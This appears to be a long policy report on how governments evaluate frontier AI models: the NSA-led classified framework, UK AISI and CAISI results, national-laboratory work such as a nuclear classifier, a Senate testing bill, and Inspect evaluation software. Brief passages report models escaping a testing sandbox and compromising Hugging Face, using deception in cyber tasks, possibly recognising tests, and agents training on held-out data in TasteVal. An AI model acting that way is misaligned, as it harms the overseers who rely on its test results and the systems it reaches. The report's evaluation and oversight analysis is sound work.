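The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. The benchmark and thresholds are classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is unclassified but still unpublished. On 4 August officials went through it with a small group of companies, which could not scan or photograph the final text and have had to work from memory.

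Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Attendees told Axios that a covered model must be state-of-the-art, a national security risk, and closed, meaning that the developer keeps its weights private. The framework does not clearly define the first two terms. It excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the leading Chinese models that most worry US officials. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Nolan took this to mean that even the developer's own staff might have limited access, which would seriously hinder a company that uses its unreleased models for research.

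Officials from several agencies share the review. In September, companies still did not know exactly who would see their models or how to start the process. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to "you know when you're making a new" one. Opponents sued federal agencies over the undisclosed framework that month, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

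The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased one. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays their release, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is right, the government has something close to the approval process that the order says it does not create. VandeHei did not name the models or say what would have happened if a company had refused, so it is unclear how voluntary these delays were.

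The same report contains the best argument for using the NSA. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and issued guidance on how. Few other public bodies could have judged how serious the discovery was. But the government and the companies kept it secret for months, and outsiders cannot check whether they waited too long to warn people.

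### Britain keeps a civilian body in charge

AISI also draws on intelligence staff, who help it work out who might misuse a model and how. The connection goes back to the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose advisory board in 2023 included the director of GCHQ. AISI can use the NCSC's knowledge of current attacks. But AISI chooses the tests, runs them and publishes many of the results. Neither AISI nor GCHQ decides whether a model belongs to a special legal category. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of AISI's cyber work depends on GCHQ.

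AISI's publications show that test results can be made public even when secret knowledge was used to design the test. Besides its Mythos scores, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A hospital or bank can use that estimate to judge roughly how long it has before criminals can download abilities that only a few companies control now. AISI also published an account of an accident in its own testing, which a classified programme could easily have kept secret.

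The United States used to have a similar arrangement. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce with experts from the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A month later, the executive order reversed these roles. It put the NSA's director in charge of designation and gave NIST only a consulting role on the benchmark.

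### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's summary of the story, which relied on unnamed sources, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of them. CAISI was to continue testing internally while the government carried out the order. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

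Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings, and that its public work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He also called the NSA's expertise critical and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI.

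CAISI published again within weeks. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, released on 17 July, found that the Chinese model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with (summarised in CAISI, 2026). Six days later, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. In August, CAISI assessed another Z.ai model.

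Since June, every assessment of a specific model in NIST's list of updates has been of a Chinese model. CAISI had also published reports on DeepSeek before the halt, so it is hard to tell how much difference the instruction made. But the public can now read government reports on weak safeguards in Chinese models and has no comparable reports on American models, which far more Americans use. This selection gives a one-sided picture even if each report is accurate.

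### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The order's text is a little more ambiguous, because three agencies build the benchmark together and the sentence that gives the director the final "determination" could refer to the threshold, to individual models or to both. Under any of these readings, everyone who could correct the director works for the same administration.

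A mistake in the benchmark could be hard to notice. Suppose it tests whether a model can find flaws in software but not whether it can trick employees into handing over passwords. A model with modest technical skills that was good at deceiving people would score below the threshold, and the NSA would have no other score to reveal the problem. AISI's accident shows that models do use deception in cyber tasks. An outside expert who saw the list of tasks might quickly spot the omission.

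The NSA's other missions make outside checking more important. Besides testing defences, the agency has been measuring how well Mythos can break into networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Defense One. One recently departed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament". A related presidential directive orders security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. An agency that wants a powerful hacking model for itself might be reluctant to conclude that the model is too dangerous to exist, or might want to delay a public release to keep its advantage. The encryption warning is only one case, but it suggests that the NSA sometimes puts defence first, since weak foreign encryption would help its code-breakers.

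Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would put a civilian body in charge, said that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". A civilian agency would reduce the conflict between missions, but it would have to rebuild some of the NSA's expertise or borrow it, as AISI does.

### How much a government could safely publish

Some secrecy is justified. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is otherwise very critical, but it accepts that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secret test questions are also less likely to leak into training data and inflate later scores. But these reasons apply much more strongly to some information than to the rest.

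| Information | Help to an attacker | Help to someone checking the test |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks and the prompts that produced them | High | Moderate |
| The secret test tasks | High | High |
| The threshold for a covered model | Low, though a developer could aim just below it | High |
| Scores on a public benchmark | Low once the model is available | High |
| Number of attempts, computing budget, safeguards on or off | Low | High |
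| How many models the government has reviewed or delayed | Very low | High |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of partial publication. It appeared a week after Kimi K3's release and before the planned release of the model's weights. One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, the practice network that AISI had used for Mythos, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

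Readers can check much of this. Anyone with access to Kimi K3 can rerun the public benchmark. The report also discloses that Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so readers can calculate that the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The report contains no working attacks, so it gives attackers little help. The American results are harder to check because the report groups the strongest models together and the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users cannot remove.

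The administration could publish similar reports on American models once those models are available, along with yearly counts of the models it has reviewed, delayed or rejected. That would meet much of Budd's request and help Congress judge whether the voluntary scheme had become compulsory. It would not completely satisfy the critics, because they could not tell from the scores whether the secret tasks measure the right abilities or whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently.

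Independent review requires access to the classified material. Hickok notes that the order neither gives a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, nor requires unclassified summaries. Congress could ask for both. The auditors would still need technical help to judge a hacking benchmark, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests getting it from federally funded research centers, whose staff already work with classified material.

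## Using national laboratories and federally funded research centers

The US government already pays thousands of scientists who can work with classified material but are not civil servants. Many of them work at the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, nearly all of which are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The government owns the site and the equipment, while a contractor runs the laboratory and employs the staff. At Los Alamos, the contractor is Triad National Security, which works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

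Federal pay scales do not apply because the contractor is the employer. The department reviews the contractor's pay system, and contracting rules limit how much of one person's pay the government will reimburse. But that limit has been above $600,000 in recent years, compared with a maximum of $195,200 on the ordinary civil service scale. A laboratory can compete with universities and many technology firms on pay, but it can't match what AI companies pay and has no stock to offer.

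Another agency can use these people without recruiting them. The agency and the laboratory first agree on a scope of work and a price. The Energy Department then checks that the work suits the laboratory, will not disrupt the department's own programmes and does not compete directly with private firms. If it approves, the agency transfers the money and the laboratory assigns staff. The agency pays the full cost, including a share of the laboratory's spending on buildings, security and management, but it can buy six weeks of a weapons physicist's time with no obligation to continue.

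For AI testing, the weapons scientists are the hardest part of a laboratory to replace. American law treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, so an AI company's staff usually cannot lawfully check whether a model's answer about weapon design is right.

The laboratories also have computers that can run AI models on classified networks. In 2025, Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network and then installed OpenAI's reasoning models on it (NNSA, 2025). NNSA (2026) announced in July that Los Alamos will get two more machines, Mission and Vision, built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise with NVIDIA chips. CAISSI could use such capacity because in May 2026, when it was called CAISI, it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate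 Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). But Los Alamos uses Venado for national security research, so another agency's tests would have to compete for time on it.

### The nuclear classifier

NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The testers later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After a year of testing, NNSA, the laboratories and Anthropic began building a classifier to separate worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

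NNSA first wrote a list of signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it and turn it into the classifier. Anthropic then used NNSA's examples to generate test prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked the classifier's answers, Anthropic adjusted it, and they repeated the cycle. The process didn't require NNSA to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations.

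In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless conversations would have a 45 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80.

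An error rate of 1 per cent would produce many false alarms in real use, because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, the classifier would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged people who were only discussing news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system, which summarised flagged conversations together, correctly classed these as harmless.

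The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and somebody working on a real weapon would probably be more careful. Anthropic's account does not mention a final test on prompts that were not used to adjust the classifier, so the 94.8 per cent figure may be somewhat too high.

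These figures all measure the filter. They don't show what NNSA's testers got the models to say, so an outsider cannot judge how dangerous Claude would have been without the filter. The project is better evidence about how to divide the work. Government scientists supplied nuclear knowledge that Anthropic could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic's engineers did the machine learning. About sixteen months passed between the first tests and the announcement.

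### A biology experiment at Los Alamos

Los Alamos and OpenAI tried to measure whether a model helps an untrained person do practical laboratory work. Earlier tests had found that ChatGPT-4 gave mild help with written tasks related to biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). But growing a pathogen also takes manual skill, which a written test cannot measure.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked at a laboratory bench. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet. Each volunteer had about three days to put a gene for proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin, into *E. coli* bacteria and get the bacteria to produce it. The researchers then used a mass spectrometer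 to check whether each volunteer had succeeded.

Three of the five people with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt, bringing the totals to four and two, although the paper gives three for the group without the model.

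The study had other problems besides its sample. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, which would tend to hide a difference between the groups. The researchers also concluded that the task was too easy for people without the model. National laboratory staff may also learn bench work faster than most novices.

The observations are more useful than the success rates. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have. o1's text answers were better, but often so long that they slowed people down. A benchmark of written questions would probably have missed both problems.

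Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this should not aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They recommend recording how each person does at every stage of the task. That recommendation is good, but a later trial suggests that they are too pessimistic about statistical significance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the comparison was very unlikely to detect a modest benefit. Still, a trial of that size can rule out a very large benefit, which a study of ten volunteers could not do.

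The Los Alamos study was also slow. The laboratory announced the study in July 2024, when it planned to test GPT-4o, and published the results in December 2025, after OpenAI had released models newer than o1. A government with two weeks to test a model before release could not use this method, but it could use such studies to check whether its quick written tests predict what people can do at a lab bench.

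Published laboratory results on chemical weapons risk are harder to find, and outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories have done less of this work or classified more of it. The most visible laboratory projects of 2026 use AI for research rather than test its dangers. The weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel under the Energy Department's $5 billion Genesis Mission (Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*).

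### The bill to make testing compulsory

Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the laboratories voluntarily. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want to require developers to cooperate. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing programme. The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as California's law. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

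Developers would have to take part and give the department whatever it requested, which could include code, training data, model weights and details of the training. They could not release a model, even as a free download, until they had complied. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit. By comparison, California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million.

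The bill explicitly names model weights, while the EU AI Act leaves it unclear whether they are covered. But the bill is weaker than the EU law in one respect, because a developer that took part in testing and supplied information could legally release a model even if it had done badly. The department would send the developer a report on the results and, within 360 days of enactment, would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

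The bill does not mention the national laboratories, but the department would almost certainly need them to start testing within 90 days. The bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) points out, so the laboratories would have to take people and computer time from other work. The same commentary calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because it would punish companies for withholding information without giving the department formal power to regulate them. The tests would also have to cover risks to civil liberties and labour markets, which weapons scientists know little about.

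S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a potentially useful supporter because she chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026). In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

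On 29 September 2026, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked a different AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so Hawley and Blumenthal will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

### Research centers as outside assessors

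FFRDCs could also check the government's own tests. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by Mingyan Liu to use them as assessors in the classified process that Executive Order 14409 created. The Defense Department would choose the centers. Liu names four candidates: the National Security Engineering Center at MITRE, a non-profit that runs several FFRDCs; the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses; MIT's Lincoln Laboratory; and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. All four have AI and cybersecurity experience, secure buildings, and existing defense contracts.

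The proposal follows the federal scheme for approving cloud services, in which an outside assessor examines a product's security and officials decide whether to authorise it. Here, a center would be the assessor, and the agencies would keep the final decision. Liu argues that the centers would have no financial stake in the result, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for money. She accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Time could be the tighter limit, since the executive order gives the government at most 30 days of early access.

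These centers would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center on Liu's list, so that center would be checking a process that its own sponsor leads. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a safer choice, though both are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for the reviews separately and requiring the center to send its findings to the intelligence committees as well as to the NSA.

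The Energy Department's laboratories could also help write the standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, would have them work with NIST and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI, much as the department already does for nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would then check the companies' safeguards. Weapons scientists are well qualified to judge how much a piece of nuclear information would help an attacker, even without knowing how the model was trained.

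### Price, missing skills and company partnerships

Laboratory scientists are expensive. Suppose a scientist earns $200,000 and the laboratory charges the agency two and a half times that (a rough guess) to cover benefits, security, buildings and management as well. A year of the scientist's time would then cost $500,000, or nearly $280 an hour. Twenty such scientists would use up CAISI's whole $10 million budget.

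Laboratory time compares better with the other routes than the earlier estimates suggest, because those estimates ($430,000 per productive year for a borrowed professor and $223,000 for an NSA specialist) leave out most of the government's own overheads, which a laboratory includes in its bill. A weapons physicist also needs little training to judge whether an answer about weapons is correct. An agency that needs that judgement for six weeks pays about $58,000, but buying laboratory time is a poor way to staff a team that runs general tests all year.

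Paying more would not fix the shortage of people who have worked on a frontier training run. The laboratories employ many experts in large-scale computing, and some of them train scientific models, but AI companies train the frontier models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) credits OpenAI with providing both the models for the study and "insights into their functionality". Anthropic's staff built the nuclear classifier. Neither project required laboratory scientists to draw out the full ability of an unfamiliar model and defend the result against its developer. An agency that sent the laboratories a model to test would still have to supply people who could do both.

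The laboratories' growing partnerships with AI companies are a more serious objection. After President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, NNSA asked AI developers and others for ideas on "long-term collaborations", including the development of AI on classified systems. Anthropic has described a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department and said it wants to expand it, with its own engineers supporting the laboratories' scientists.

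A laboratory that relies on a company's model for research has a reason to avoid a quarrel with that company, even if the laboratory is the one paying. Los Alamos paid for the biology study from its own research funds, which kept OpenAI from controlling the budget, but OpenAI could still have withdrawn its cooperation. S. 2938 would prevent companies from withdrawing cooperation. The Energy Department would still have an interest in good relations with them, because it would be testing the same models it relied on for the Genesis Mission.

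An agency that buys laboratory time can avoid some of this conflict by choosing a laboratory that does not use the developer's models and by securing the right to publish the findings itself. Agencies will have fewer such laboratories to choose from as more laboratories adopt models from the same few companies. The choice is already limited for nuclear weapons, because only a few laboratories have scientists who can check the models' answers.

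## Open-source evaluation software such as Inspect

Professors, fellows and laboratory scientists who test a model all need software that sends it questions, runs its commands somewhere safe and records what happened. AISI released its free testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. Anyone can download it, read the code and change it. A team with no former AI company employees could run its first test the day it installs Inspect, though that test might not be very useful.

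### Building an evaluation in Inspect

An evaluation in Inspect is a short program called a task, which has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions and, for each one, the right answer or notes on how to grade it. The solver controls how the model goes about answering, and the scorer marks the answer. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for the project, explains these parts with examples.

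One example tests advice on cybersecurity. In one question, the model has to identify the settings that make a web cookie secure, and the right answer lists three. The solver sends the model the question with an instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert. Correct answers can be worded in many ways, so the scorer uses a model to judge whether the response matches the right answer. The whole task takes fewer than 30 lines of code, and switching to another company's model means changing one name in the command that runs the task.

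The model under test grades its own answers unless the user names a different grader, and a beginner could easily miss this default.

A capture-the-flag task needs more parts. The solver is an agent with tools for running commands and Python code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that protects the evaluator's own systems. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. In the documentation's example, the model gets three attempts and 30 messages. Both limits affect what the score means, since a model can pass on its third attempt or fail because it needed a 31st message.

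Sandboxes can also fail. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A team that tests a model that is good at hacking needs someone who can secure a sandbox, because installing the standard one may not be enough.

Inspect saves a log of each run, which evaluators can read in a web browser. They might find that the grader marked a correct answer wrong because of its wording. Another team can also use the log to check the evaluators' work.

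### From a score to a conclusion

Suppose a team writes 100 harder security questions and model A answers 30 of them correctly. Inspect can report the accuracy, 30 per cent, together with its standard error, which measures how much the score would vary if the team had happened to choose different questions of the same kind:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so here it runs from about 21 to 39 per cent.

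If model B answers 40 correctly and the team treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 6.7 points. The interval for the difference runs from 3 points in A's favour to 23 points in B's. The team cannot rule out that the models are equally good, so an adviser who told a minister that B was "a third better" would overstate the evidence.

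The team can learn more by comparing the models question by question. Suppose B was right on 14 questions that A got wrong, and A was right on four that B got wrong. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 4.1 points, and the interval runs from 2 to 18 points in B's favour. If the split had been 25 and 15, the difference would still be 10 points, but the result would be inconclusive. The logs already contain the data for this calculation.

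Adding questions also helps, but slowly. The documentation suggests running only 50 questions while developing a test, which is a sensible number for finding bugs but too small for most comparisons.

| Questions | 95% interval for a score of 30% | Lead another model needs before chance is an unlikely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% to 43% | About 19 points |
| 100 | 21% to 39% | About 13 points |
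| 400 | 25.5% to 34.5% | About 6.5 points |
| 1,000 | 27% to 33% | About 4 points |

The last column treats the scores as independent, so a question-by-question comparison can often detect a smaller lead. Running the same 100 questions ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it is not a substitute for running 1,000 different questions.

### Who uses Inspect, and how it is changing

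AISI uses Inspect to test frontier models, and the software has become a standard tool in AI safety research, according to VIPS's *Inspect AI*, a college teaching page. Nobody has a reliable count of its users, because people can install it without telling AISI. Use inside AI companies is especially hard for outsiders to see.

Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 ready-made tests. According to Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals*, the project began in 2024 with contributions from AISI, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the library and now accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a fault can report it and upload the logs that show it. The restriction on code should keep out careless work, but it leaves a small group to look after a very large collection.

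Inspect changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven versions between 6 and 31 October. Some added support for new models, such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra, so users didn't each have to add it themselves. Others fixed errors that could have changed results. Two of the scorers had been giving full marks whenever the right answer turned into an empty string during processing. In another bug, when requests for different models run through Hugging Face's software arrived together, Inspect could answer all of them with the first request's model. A team comparing two models might therefore have compared one with itself.

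Another change altered the order in which some tests send text and images, and the developers warned that rerunning those tests might give different scores. A team should therefore record which version of Inspect it used for each result. Before announcing that a new model is better than an old one, the team should rerun the old model on the version used for the new one.

Even with this upkeep, shared software saves a lot of work. If building something similar took three engineers a year, which is a guess, their pay and pensions at the top of AISI's scale would cost about £500,000 before any testing began. New staff can learn one tool instead of a different one for each project, and the tests and logs remain when people leave.

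Repeatability may matter more than the money. AISI has run the same 32-step network attack on Mythos Preview, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could also complete it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. Officials can compare the results because the task stayed the same.

Companies' own figures are harder to compare. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2 per cent. About two hours later the figure was 2 per cent, and the previous model's had been lowered from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found the changes by checking archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. That may well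 be true, but readers had no log to check it against.

### NIST's platform and Anthropic's Petri

The American standards agency, NIST, took a different approach with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which it announced on 27 July (NIST, 2026). AITE keeps the test data secret and runs the models in an isolated environment. A data provider, such as a research group, gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. A model provider submits a model. NIST scores all the models in the same way. It then tells data providers how well the leading models did on their task, and tells model providers how their models compare with others.

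NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says that participation in the evaluation is voluntary and that testing was due to begin in August. In the first three tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, so AITE doesn't yet do the work of AISI or its American counterpart.

Inspect's design could suit testing with secret questions, since an intelligence agency could supply questions about a threat without publishing them. But the agency would also have to keep them from the model's developer. When a government tests an unreleased model through the developer's API, the questions go to the developer's computers, and the developer could record them. Running the model on government computers avoids this, but the government then has to protect the weights from theft.

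Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Inspect suits a team that already has a list of questions or tasks, while a team can use Petri to look for bad behaviour in situations that nobody has written out in advance. But a test made up by an agent is harder to repeat exactly, and somebody has to judge whether a strange response reveals a real problem or just an implausible situation.

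### What ready-made tests leave out

A government with a library of 200 tests still has to decide which harms to worry about. In August 2026 NIST published a draft method, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, for organisations that want to build assessments around their own aims. It has four stages, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). With a method like this, a team can avoid choosing tests simply because they are available, but it still needs people who know what attackers want and lack.

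Elicitation is a bigger gap for a team without former AI company staff. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that models must work out how to play, GPT-6 Astra scored about 63 per cent with the standard testing software. R&D World reported that it scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter from OpenAI that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. Adding more questions would not have revealed this 37-point difference, because the standard error measures only sampling variation. An outside team could have asked OpenAI for the adapter, but only if it knew that losing the reasoning between calls might matter.

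Computing can also be expensive. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at the cyber range, so ten attempts could use a billion. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost $5,000. Measuring one model's success rate on this one test with reasonable precision would take 80 attempts and cost $40,000.

Public tests lose value as they spread, because their questions and solutions end up in training data and a high score may then reflect memory. ExploitBench, the browser-hacking benchmark that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3 in July, already shows signs of this. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on it but only 39 per cent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The newer flaws in the rebuilt benchmark may also be harder to exploit, so leaked answers may not explain the whole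 drop. But a government that saw only the 100 per cent would have overestimated the model's ability to attack flaws that nobody has written about.

The usual defence against leaked test questions is to write private ones and compare a model's scores on them with its scores on public questions of similar difficulty. Much higher scores on the public questions suggest that they leaked into the model's training data. However, someone has to keep writing new questions, and those on biology or network attacks must be written by an expert.

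Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, as METR warned about Claude Opus 4.6, and a well-known public test is probably the easiest to recognise. The AI Security Institute has tested three Anthropic models in simulations where they worked as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage the research. Good behaviour in these simulations is reassuring only if the model believed they were real. Inspect can log what the model wrote, including any remark about being tested, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can vary how realistic the scenario is and check whether the behaviour changes. Simulating a company convincingly enough for a frontier model takes much more skill than running a question set.

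### How far AI can replace expert judgement

A government short of experts could use AI models for some of the work those experts would do. So far, the models' performance has depended a lot on whether the work produces a quick, measurable result.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments. The model under test proposed each experiment, a second AI model wrote and ran the code, and the first model used the results to plan the next experiment. The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. Twenty-four human experts did the same tasks with the same coding model and computing budget, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached the baseline score with less than half the computing time (a 2.3-fold advantage, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15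 to 4.37) and at about one-thirtieth of the experts' cost.

AI agents have also done well at fixing measurable faults in models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods to correct ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

Elicitation is partly this kind of work, because an evaluator changes a prompt or tool, sees whether the score rises and tries again. AI agents could therefore make up for some of the experience that a team without former AI company staff lacks, but they would need supervision. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on data meant only for checking progress, which is much like tuning prompts on an evaluation's final questions. An automatic auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest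 models. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and a team that tests for dangerous abilities should expect more refusals from ordinary commercial models.

Models have done much worse where there is no score to improve. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI model wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

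The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time. Other researchers would have done so an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The same formula as before gives an interval of about 50 to 70 per cent for Fable 5 on 92 pairs, so it may have been only slightly better than a coin toss. The gap between Fable 5 and the humans is probably real, but the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals and so contain less information than 92 unrelated pairs would.

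Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Changing the order of the two proposals could also move a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

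TASTE may be a little unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and revise their scores, while each model judged alone. The researchers' scores are also an imperfect standard, since before discussion they agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time, about as often as chance. But Baig and colleagues found that newer models did no better. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both released after Fable 5, scored near chance.

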